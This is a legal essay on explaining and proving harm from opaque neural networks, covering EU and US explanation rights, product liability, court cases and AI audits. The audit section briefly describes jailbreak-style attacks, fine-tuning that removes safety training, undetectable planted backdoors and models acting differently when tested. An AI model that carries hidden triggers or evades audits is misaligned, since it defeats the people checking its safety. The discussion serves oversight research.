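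This is a sensible standard for a right meant to let people contest decisions, but it leaves the company a good deal of freedom. A company that fears a complaint can choose to report only harmless results from those 820. The judgment does not specify whether the applicant may ask the company to try a particular variation. A list of variations may also fall short of the "principles actually applied". The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a person must be able to understand which of her data were used and how. For a network in which the inputs work in combination, a few variations may not be enough to show how the data were used.

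### Secrets and false explanations

CK's case also raised the problem of untrue explanations. The Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information did not match the facts, because the company had told CK that her credit was very good while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. The CJEU held that she could obtain the actual profile and that the company had to explain how it had reached the result.

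Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied access when that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that national law cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the material contains other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

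A court that has the material can check whether the company's explanation is true, perhaps with an expert's help, even if the applicant never sees the formula. For an opaque network, the court or its expert would need to rerun her file with the stated changes, so the company would have to hand over a working copy of the model or let the expert query it. The judgment does not cover these details. The expert in the case described a fixed value for each factor and ranges, which suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used something like a table of points, so the CJEU has yet to apply its standard to anything as hard to interpret as a large network.

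The judgment settles that a right to explanation exists and covers the individual result. Selbst and Powles were closer to the outcome than Wachter and her colleagues, who were right about the wording, but the CJEU did not treat it as decisive. The judgment leaves national courts largely to decide how deep the explanation must go. Enforcement is another weakness, since in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling in her favour, CK was still in litigation about a phone contract.

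### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose text Górski reproduces, contains a second right, which does not require the decision to be fully automated. A person can invoke it if a decision based on output from a high-risk system affects her significantly and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, except systems for critical infrastructure.

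Her claim is against the deployer, which in a credit case is normally the bank. The bank must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played and of the main elements of the decision. Even if the network is opaque, the bank can describe its role by saying that it refuses anyone who scores below 90 and that she scored 88. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include whatever lowered her score. If they do, the bank may have to get that information from the scoring company, because Article 86 makes the bank responsible for the explanation and the SCHUFA judgment found that a bank using another company's score generally lacks this information.

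It is hard to say from what date people can use this right. Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that the amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, gives to every provision without a special date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules. Law firms' summaries, such as Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, list credit assessment among the uses whose obligations moved to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

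A bank would have two good arguments against a claim made before December 2027. First, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the bank could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. Second, the European Union rewrote the rule on older systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, its operator now comes under the Act only after a significant change in the system's design. Read literally, this covers Article 86 too, and would exempt a bank that started using its network in 2026 and never changed it. Courts will have to decide whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An applicant who needs an explanation now should probably rely on the GDPR instead.

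Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, since the revised Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. Article 18(8) of the directive gives consumers a right to a clear explanation when a lender assesses them by automated means, including the logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026. Górski may go slightly too far, because Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent that" another law provides the right. Article 86 could therefore still help someone like CK, if a phone contract falls outside the directive.

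### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its rules on credit are older and in some ways stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she did not meet its required score or internal standards.

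The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had not lived at her address long enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

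Choosing the principal reasons takes some arithmetic, even for a system that just adds up points. The commentary accepts two main methods. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. Suppose a lender scores two factors:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
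|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Payment record | 20 | 30 | 35 |

The rule lets a lender compare a rejected applicant with either those who just passed or all applicants, even when the two comparisons give different main reasons for the rejection. For example, one applicant lost 15 points on her credit history and 10 on her payment record compared with those who just passed, so the main reason is her credit history. But when she is compared with all applicants, she lost 10 points on her credit history and 15 on her payment record, which makes her payment record the main reason.

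A lender that uses a neural network has to choose a method for dividing the score among the factors, because the network does not assign points to them. One such method, Shapley values, depends on the choice of baseline in much the same way. A lender can therefore produce a list of reasons for any network but may struggle to show that the list is accurate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a May 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a second circular, in September 2023, it added that lenders cannot just tick the nearest item on the sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit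 because of what she bought or where, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason.

The status of this guidance is now doubtful. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, and neither circular is a reliable guide to what it would enforce today. But even if both have lapsed, they only interpreted duties that Congress and the regulation had already imposed. Lenders must still give specific reasons, and Regulation B has no exception for models that are hard to explain. The bureau may now be less likely to question how lenders produced those reasons.

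### Secrecy and complexity in two American cases

Americans can also rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process when a public body makes the decision. In two well-known cases, people invoked this guarantee to challenge scoring systems, and the main obstacle in both was secrecy.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, although he could not examine how COMPAS had scored him. The court reasoned that he could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred courts from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports that contain a score to warn judges that the method is secret and that the score describes groups, not individuals. This warning does not give the defendant reasons for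 the score.

In 2017, a federal court allowed Houston teachers to proceed with a due process claim against their school district. The district used a company's secret software to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The court let the claim proceed because the district did not check the scores and teachers had no meaningful way to find out whether a score contained an error. The judge did not think the company had to reveal its secrets, since the district could stop using secret scores for such decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

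Disclosure would have solved most of the problem in both cases. Three short rules predict about as well as COMPAS, so a secret formula for the same task need not be hard to follow. In Houston, the teachers would have needed the data as well as the formula, because each teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, and correcting one score could change the rest. With both, an expert could have recalculated the scores and found any mistakes.

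If both systems had been neural networks with published weights, an expert could still have run Loomis's answers through the network and confirmed that it produced his score. This check is useful because someone can lose a job or be denied parole because of a clerical error. But neither Loomis nor the expert could have learned from the weights why his answers produced a high score, or argued that the reason was a bad one. The Houston ruling was about checking scores for errors, whereas the CJEU requires an explanation that the person affected can understand.

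### One refused applicant

Suppose Lena applies online for a loan. A credit agency's neural network puts her chance of repaying at 88%, and the bank automatically refuses anyone below 90%. Her file contains an unpaid phone bill, and she has lived at her address for 14 months. Either having no unpaid bill or having lived there for three years would alone have raised her score to 91%. The table shows what she could do about three possible problems with the refusal, assuming that a European court accepts an explanation of how different data would have changed the result.

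| Problem | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The bill belongs to a previous tenant. | The agency must give her a copy of her data and can tell her that she would have passed without the bill. She can have the entry corrected and contest the refusal. | The notice should list the unpaid bill if it was a principal reason. She can get a free copy of her credit report and dispute the entry, but nobody has to tell her whether correcting it will be enough. |
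| The bill is hers, but she thinks 14 months at an address says little about her. | She can learn that three years would have been enough, and can demand that a person reconsider the decision. | The notice may list "length of residence". The lender need not say how much it counted, and she has no right to a human review. |
| The network marks down her neighbourhood, where most people share her ethnic origin. | She finds out only if the agency reports what a different address would have done. | She finds out only if the lender lists the neighbourhood as a principal reason. |

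An explanation helps Lena most with the mistaken bill, because even an imperfect attribution could alert her to the mistake. The American notice has an advantage here because it arrives without a detailed request. In Europe, she has to know that the agency exists and ask it, and the agency normally has a month to reply.

She is in a weaker position if the facts are right. A bank employee who reviews her case in Europe can listen to her, but the GDPR does not oblige him to change the result, and he may know no better than she does why the network gives weight to 14 months at an address. He can still ask whether the bank would defend refusing her on that ground.

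A letter about Lena's own file is not enough for the third problem under either system. Even if she learned that a different address would have raised her score, the agency might reply that the neighbourhood has more unpaid debts. Testing for discrimination requires comparing many applicants, and neither the GDPR's right of access nor Regulation B entitles her to that comparison.

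## Proving fault, defect and causation in court

A right to reasons does not provide compensation, so a patient injured after a network's error usually has to sue for it. Most of the evidence she needs is on someone else's computers.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove damage, fault and causation. A product liability claim requires proof of a defect instead of fault. Fault is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take, though some laws require intent instead. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may fairly expect, however careful its maker was. To prove causation, the claimant must usually show that the damage would not have happened without the fault or defect, and often also that damage of this kind was foreseeable.

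Opacity makes fault, defect and causation harder to prove. A developer accused of fault can argue that nobody could have predicted the output, so no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. A claimant who alleges a defect in a car's brakes can show the court a snapped cable, but a faulty network has no broken part to show, only weights set by training. A hospital that tested its network carelessly can still dispute causation by arguing that nobody knows whether better testing would have helped the patient.

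### Bathaee's argument about intent and causation

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that missing evidence is only part of the difficulty. Intent and causation are among the most common tests in American law, and courts developed them for human conduct. Lawyers can cross-examine a person, read her emails and rely on rules of thumb about how people behave, but a black-box system provides no comparable evidence. If its creators could not foresee what it would do, its behaviour also reveals little about what they intended.

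Bathaee separates three kinds of intent test. Some concern whether a person meant to cause a forbidden effect, such as a manipulated market. Others concern a person's reasons for acting. A third group makes intent a threshold requirement, so that a claim of unconstitutional discrimination, for example, fails without proof of discriminatory intent. Suppose an investment fund trains a network only to make money, and it learns to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, which moves prices in its favour. A trader who did this deliberately would be guilty of manipulation, but the fund's managers never had that purpose, and the law does not recognise purposes in a network. Huberman similarly worries that accidents may be impossible to trace to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user.

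Bathaee rejects both transparency rules and strict liability. Transparency rules would be expensive for new companies and could amount to a ban on any network that nobody knows how to make transparent. Strict liability is meant to encourage precautions, but he thinks a company cannot take precautions against effects it cannot foresee. He proposes a sliding scale instead. When a system only advises a person, the existing tests should mostly still work. When it acts by itself, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they watched it.

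His argument is most convincing for laws that punish only deliberate conduct, because proof that the fund's managers were careless would not satisfy them. It is weaker for negligence, because courts generally require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Any hospital can foresee that software for detecting sepsis will miss some patients. The objection to strict liability is also overstated. A company that knows roughly how often its product injures people can test it more, restrict its use or withdraw it, even if it cannot foresee any particular injury.

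Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that AI systems do harm only through the ways people apply them, so the difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to one injury. The developer, the supplier of the training data, the hospital and the doctor may each have played a part. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, agrees that people control every step from choosing the data to tuning the model, but finds very few legal options against companies that make unsafe AI products, so a victim may still lose when there are people to blame.

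Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product behaved. Florida has such a presumption, and *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court there upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. A single explosion is strong evidence of a defect because cars should not explode. But if a network's maker has said that it misses 3% of tumours, one missed tumour is consistent with that rate, and a claimant will usually need a pattern of errors to show a defect.

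### Running the system again

A fact made a difference to a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Gershman, Kortz and colleagues (2017) include "would changing this factor have changed the decision?" among the questions a legal explanation should be able to answer. An expert can often answer this question for a neural network without looking inside it, by running the system again with only that fact changed.

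The expert needs the exact version of the weights, the complete input and the settings. For a chatbot, the input includes any hidden instructions the company placed before the conversation and any documents the system looked up, and the settings include the random numbers it used to pick each word. She should first run the system with all of these unchanged. If this does not reproduce the original output, part of the record is missing or wrong.

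If only the random numbers are missing, she can run the system many times and compare rates. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to a child, and the pharmacy had carelessly left out an instruction to ask for the patient's age. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the dangerous answer without the instruction, and p₀ the share with it. If the instruction never causes a dangerous answer that would not have occurred anyway, the chance that its absence made the difference in this case is

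(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the rate is 40% without the instruction and 4% with it, the result is 0.9, which should satisfy a court that asks what is more likely than not. If the rates are 6% and 4%, the result is only a third, and the child's family would probably lose, although the pharmacy was just as careless. The result exceeds one half only when leaving out the instruction more than doubles the rate.

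The method can fail even with a perfect record. Changing one fact may create an impossible case, such as a patient with severe blood loss and a normal pulse, and the network's response to that case is poor evidence about real patients. There may also be more than one sufficient cause. Under loan model B, either a short credit history or a missed payment was enough for a refusal, so if an applicant had both, removing one changes nothing and neither seems to have mattered. Courts have faced this problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed, and American courts have held a person who started one of the fires liable. The expert can find such causes by changing several facts together, but only if she thinks of the right ones.

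Faults in training are harder to test because the expert can't do it by changing the input. If a developer left out images from an older scanner, the expert would have to train the network again with those images. Since a new network can differ from the old one just because of its random starting point, she would need to train several with the images and several without. That may be affordable for a small classifier, but it would cost too much for a large language model in a dispute over one injury. Conversations are also hard to test, because once the chatbot gives a different answer, nobody knows what the user would have written next.

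Chesterman notes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that courts can order disclosure to deal with secrecy and call experts to deal with complexity, but that naturally opaque systems may require new forms of explanation, or acceptance that some decisions have none. Rerunning the system addresses part of this natural opacity, provided the company kept the necessary record and has to hand it over.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

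Claimants in the European Union will soon be able to demand such records more easily. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old law covered only products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on the 9th. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

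Software now counts as a product, so its developer is liable as a manufacturer for defects, without proof of fault. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody develops or supplies it commercially. Claimants can seek compensation for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for financial loss alone, so Lena could not use the directive against the bank that refused her a loan.

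The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to a public consultation called this burden an obstacle to making the system work. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the material in a form that is easy to understand. The manufacturer only has to disclose what it has. For a neural network, that will mean test results and logs, because nobody has a full explanation of the output.

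Article 10 then relaxes the burden of proof through a set of presumptions:

| What the claimant or the court has established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose. | The product is defective. |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. | The product is defective. |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. | The product is defective. |
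| The product is defective, and damage of this kind is typical of the defect. | The defect caused the damage. |
| Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely. | The defect, the causal link or both. |

Article 10(4), the rule about complexity, addresses opacity most directly. One example in the directive's preamble is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She must still show that the defect or causal link is likely, though she doesn't have to show what makes the system so hard to prove things about. The directive does not define "likely". In Germany, where a claimant must normally convince the judge almost completely, the rule could be a large concession. In Ireland, where she only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, it may give her little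 she didn't already have.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. If a state is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds states. Courts there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant might have a claim against the state. Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, with a few exceptions. The important exception for neural networks concerns defects that nobody could have discovered. Manufacturers normally escape liability for these, but a state whose existing law holds them liable may keep that law if it notifies the European Commission by the same deadline. Finland and Luxembourg had such laws under the old directive.

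### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose a hospital uses sepsis detection software, first sold in 2027, whose manufacturer advertises that it detects 80% of cases. Maria, a patient there, takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. She develops sepsis, the software issues no alert, treatment starts six hours late, and she dies. Her husband sues the manufacturer.

The missed alert alone does not prove a defect, since the manufacturer said that it would miss one case in five. But Maria's medical records make the claim plausible enough for disclosure, and the court orders the company to hand over its test data. An expert sorts the patients with sepsis by medication:

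| Patients with sepsis | Number | Alerts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking beta blockers | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Not taking them | 160 | 148 | 92.5% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The husband doesn't need to know how the network uses heart rate, which nobody can explain. The company sold a detector that misses most cases in a large and easily identified group, and gave no warning. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and a court could well find a defect from these figures. If the numbers were smaller and the pattern less clear, he could rely on the presumption for complex cases. If the company refused to disclose the data, the court would presume a defect.

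He also has to connect the defect with Maria's death. Late treatment is the typical result of a detector that misses sepsis, and death is a typical result of late treatment, so the court should presume the link. The company could try to rebut this presumption by running Maria's data again with the heart rates of similar patients who don't take beta blockers. If the software gives no alert in any of these runs, her medication was probably not the reason it gave none for her. The company could also show that a doctor had already recognised the sepsis, so an alert would have changed nothing.

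The company's best evidence may have nothing to do with the network. Suppose 30 in every 100 patients like Maria die when treatment is six hours late, and 20 die when it is prompt. Of the 30, ten would have survived with prompt treatment, so the chance that Maria was one of them is a third. Even a complete understanding of the network would not show whether she was. The company can therefore argue that she would more likely than not have died anyway. French courts compensate people for a lost chance of survival and German courts generally do not, so the outcome may depend on where her husband sues.

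The company could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It has to prove this, and pointing out that nobody can read the weights will not be enough, because sorting 200 patients by medication exposed the problem. The defence would be far stronger if the software failed only on a rare combination of blood results that no one had reason to test. The company cannot reduce what it owes the family by blaming a doctor who also overlooked the sepsis, because a third party's mistake does not lower the manufacturer's liability. National law may, however, allow the company to recover some of the money from the hospital.

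### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The hospital is normally not a manufacturer, so a claim against it needs proof of fault under national law. The European Commission had planned to make such claims easier with a separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) describes the proposal as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. The court would have presumed the link between the fault and the output, which is hard to trace in an opaque network, if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output caused the damage.

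The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Opponents said that companies were already having to adapt to the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and that nobody yet knew what gaps these would leave. Supporters, including Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, replied that victims would face a patchwork of national rules. One gap was already visible, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover a lost job or a refused loan. People who suffer these losses often have to claim against a deployer rather than a manufacturer. They now depend on national fault law and, for discrimination, on separate rules that can shift the burden of proof.

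### What North American claimants had to prove

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

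The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists four claims in *Benavides v. Tesla*: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The judge dismissed the last two before trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains one theory of defective design, that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not built for. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, describes the other, that the system did too little to check whether the driver was paying attention. Stempel's (2025) *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* reports that the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because owners might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

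The jury could judge two of Tesla's design choices, which an ordinary driver can understand, without anyone explaining why the network did not brake for the SUV. On causation, McGee had admitted that he was not driving safely but also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and awarded $243 million against it, most of it as punishment. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash.

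A much smaller case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was decided on fault. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him, and he did not have to show why it had made the mistake.

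*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to Bathaee's concern. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not shown that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims based on the software's effects. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. They have to identify a practice and show statistically that it disadvantages older people, but they don't need to know how the software does this. Opacity may hurt the defendant more in this kind of claim, because a defendant who wants to justify the practice must prove that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is hard to do for a network the defendant cannot explain.

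Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in cases about chatbots and suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who took his own life claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent. They allege that the company's own monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. Engineers can test how often the same model, given the same messages, responds in a harmful way, but they cannot use those tests to find out how he would have reacted to different answers. The decision not to stop a flagged conversation is easier to examine because people at the company made it and can testify.

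### Rule 707 and evidence produced by AI

Sometimes a network's output is evidence in a dispute about something else, as when a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on reliable methods. The rule does not clearly apply if a technician who knows nothing about the software prints the result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025.

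The committee revised the draft after mixed comments. Under the revision, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain the process, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But the party could still show reliability by having an expert describe the training and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. Judges would also ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. This is close to Hinton's position that performance can replace explanation, but it adds the sensible condition that the performance must be relevant to the case.

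Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a hearing on 15 October had trouble distinguishing AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported in November that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Ontario is further along. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system, how it was trained and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

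### Who bears the cost of not knowing

When nobody can find out why a network did harm, the rules on proof decide who loses:

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Who loses if the reason for the output stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Fault and causation | The claimant, if her case depends on the reason |
| Strict liability for defective products | A defect and causation | The claimant, unless the product's behaviour is enough to show a defect |
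| Strict liability for any harmful output | That the output caused the damage | The company |
| Shifted burden of proof | Enough to trigger a presumption | The company, unless it can rebut the presumption |

Suppose 60 families sue a company because its software failed to give alerts, nobody can find out why it failed, and the company's carelessness was in fact to blame in half of the cases. If the families have to prove fault and causation, all 60 lose, including 30 who should have won. If the court presumes both and the company cannot rebut this, the company pays all 60, including 30 to whom it owes nothing, so the court gets 30 cases wrong under either rule.

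The better argument for shifting the burden is that a company can reduce its ignorance. Unlike a patient, it can keep old versions of the weights, log inputs and test on different groups of patients before anyone is hurt. It has a good reason to keep records if it knows it will lose whenever they are missing. The argument is weaker when even a careful company could not have learned why the model produced its output, because shifting the burden then only moves the loss from the patient to the company. Bathaee's worry about new companies is stronger here, since a small firm might not survive a single verdict, while a large one can spread such losses over many customers.

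## Auditing a network that nobody fully understands

An audit may find a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit starts only afterwards. In an audit, people who did not build the system examine it or the organisation responsible for it, and compare what they find with a stated standard. They may look at how the organisation tests, approves and monitors its systems, at the system's outputs, or at the internals of the network.

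| Object of the audit | Example of a check | What a clean result supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Did the hospital test its network on every scanner and act on the results? | The hospital followed its procedure. | The procedure may be a poor one. |
| Outputs | Does the network miss more tumours on one scanner than on another? | Error rates are acceptable for cases like those tested. | The network may do worse on other cases. |
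| Internals | Does the network use a mark that one scanner leaves on its images? | The network probably does not rely on that mark. | It may rely on something the auditor did not look for or could not detect. |

An auditor can check a procedure or count errors without being able to explain the network, so opacity mainly limits audits of the network's internals. But any audit is worth less if the company being audited sets the standard, pays the auditor or decides what the auditor may see.

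### A bias audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is

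20% / 30% ≈ 0.67

American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. But a plaintiff like Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, could use that figure as evidence under ordinary discrimination law.

The auditor only has to count, so the method works on any network, however opaque. But the ratio alone does not reveal why the rates differ. Suppose the 400 people applied for two jobs:

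| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 120 | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| B | 12 of 80 | 24 of 160 | 15% |

The totals are still 60 men and 40 women, but within each job the tool selected men and women at the same rate. The gap comes from who applied for which job. That could be innocent, or the employer could have steered women towards job B. The auditor would have to look beyond the tool to find out.

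A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee fairness either. A tool that picked the 60 best-qualified men and 60 women at random would achieve it while passing over many of the best-qualified women. The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. Selecting 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women also gives 0.67, but that gap could easily be luck. With 200 people in each group, luck would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

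A more basic problem is that the city has barely enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the responsible city department handled complaints badly and reviewed companies' compliance inaccurately. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. None of these failures resulted from opacity, and better methods of explaining networks would not help a city that does not check whether employers have complied.

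### How much access an auditor needs

A bias auditor in New York needs only the tool's outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough to audit a powerful AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and permission to retrain the network. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had worked almost entirely with black-box access.

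Querying is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a message contains one particular ten-digit number. An auditor who sends a million messages, each with a different ten-digit number, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. With white-box access, she can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and search in the direction that makes a failure more likely. This works very well on networks that process images. It is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around this. Their programs produce attacks that look like gibberish, which a person typing questions would be very unlikely to try.

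White-box access also lets an auditor retrain the model slightly. Models pick up harmful abilities from internet text, and developers train them not to use some of these. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. If an auditor can bring an ability back this way, the developer had suppressed it without removing it. That matters most if the company lets customers retrain the model, or if someone might steal the weights. A black-box auditor often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

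Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that examining a network's internals can show that a problem is absent. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. If she trains a probe on the chatbot's activations and it cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, they regard this as stronger evidence against such flattery than many harmless conversations. This reasoning depends on the probe finding the information whenever it is there, and a linear probe may miss a pattern that the network uses in a more complicated way. A dishonest developer could also hide a problem deliberately. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some simple kinds of network a developer can plant a secret trigger that no practical test will detect, even with full access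 to the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since they never propose to stop querying. The 2024 paper overreaches only in claiming that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

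Outside-the-box access may be the most useful kind for investigating ordinary harms. In the imagined lawsuit over Maria's sepsis, the manufacturer's test data, rather than the model's weights, exposed the defect. Documents can also show what a developer knew and how it reacted, which a forum needs to know to judge the developer's conduct.

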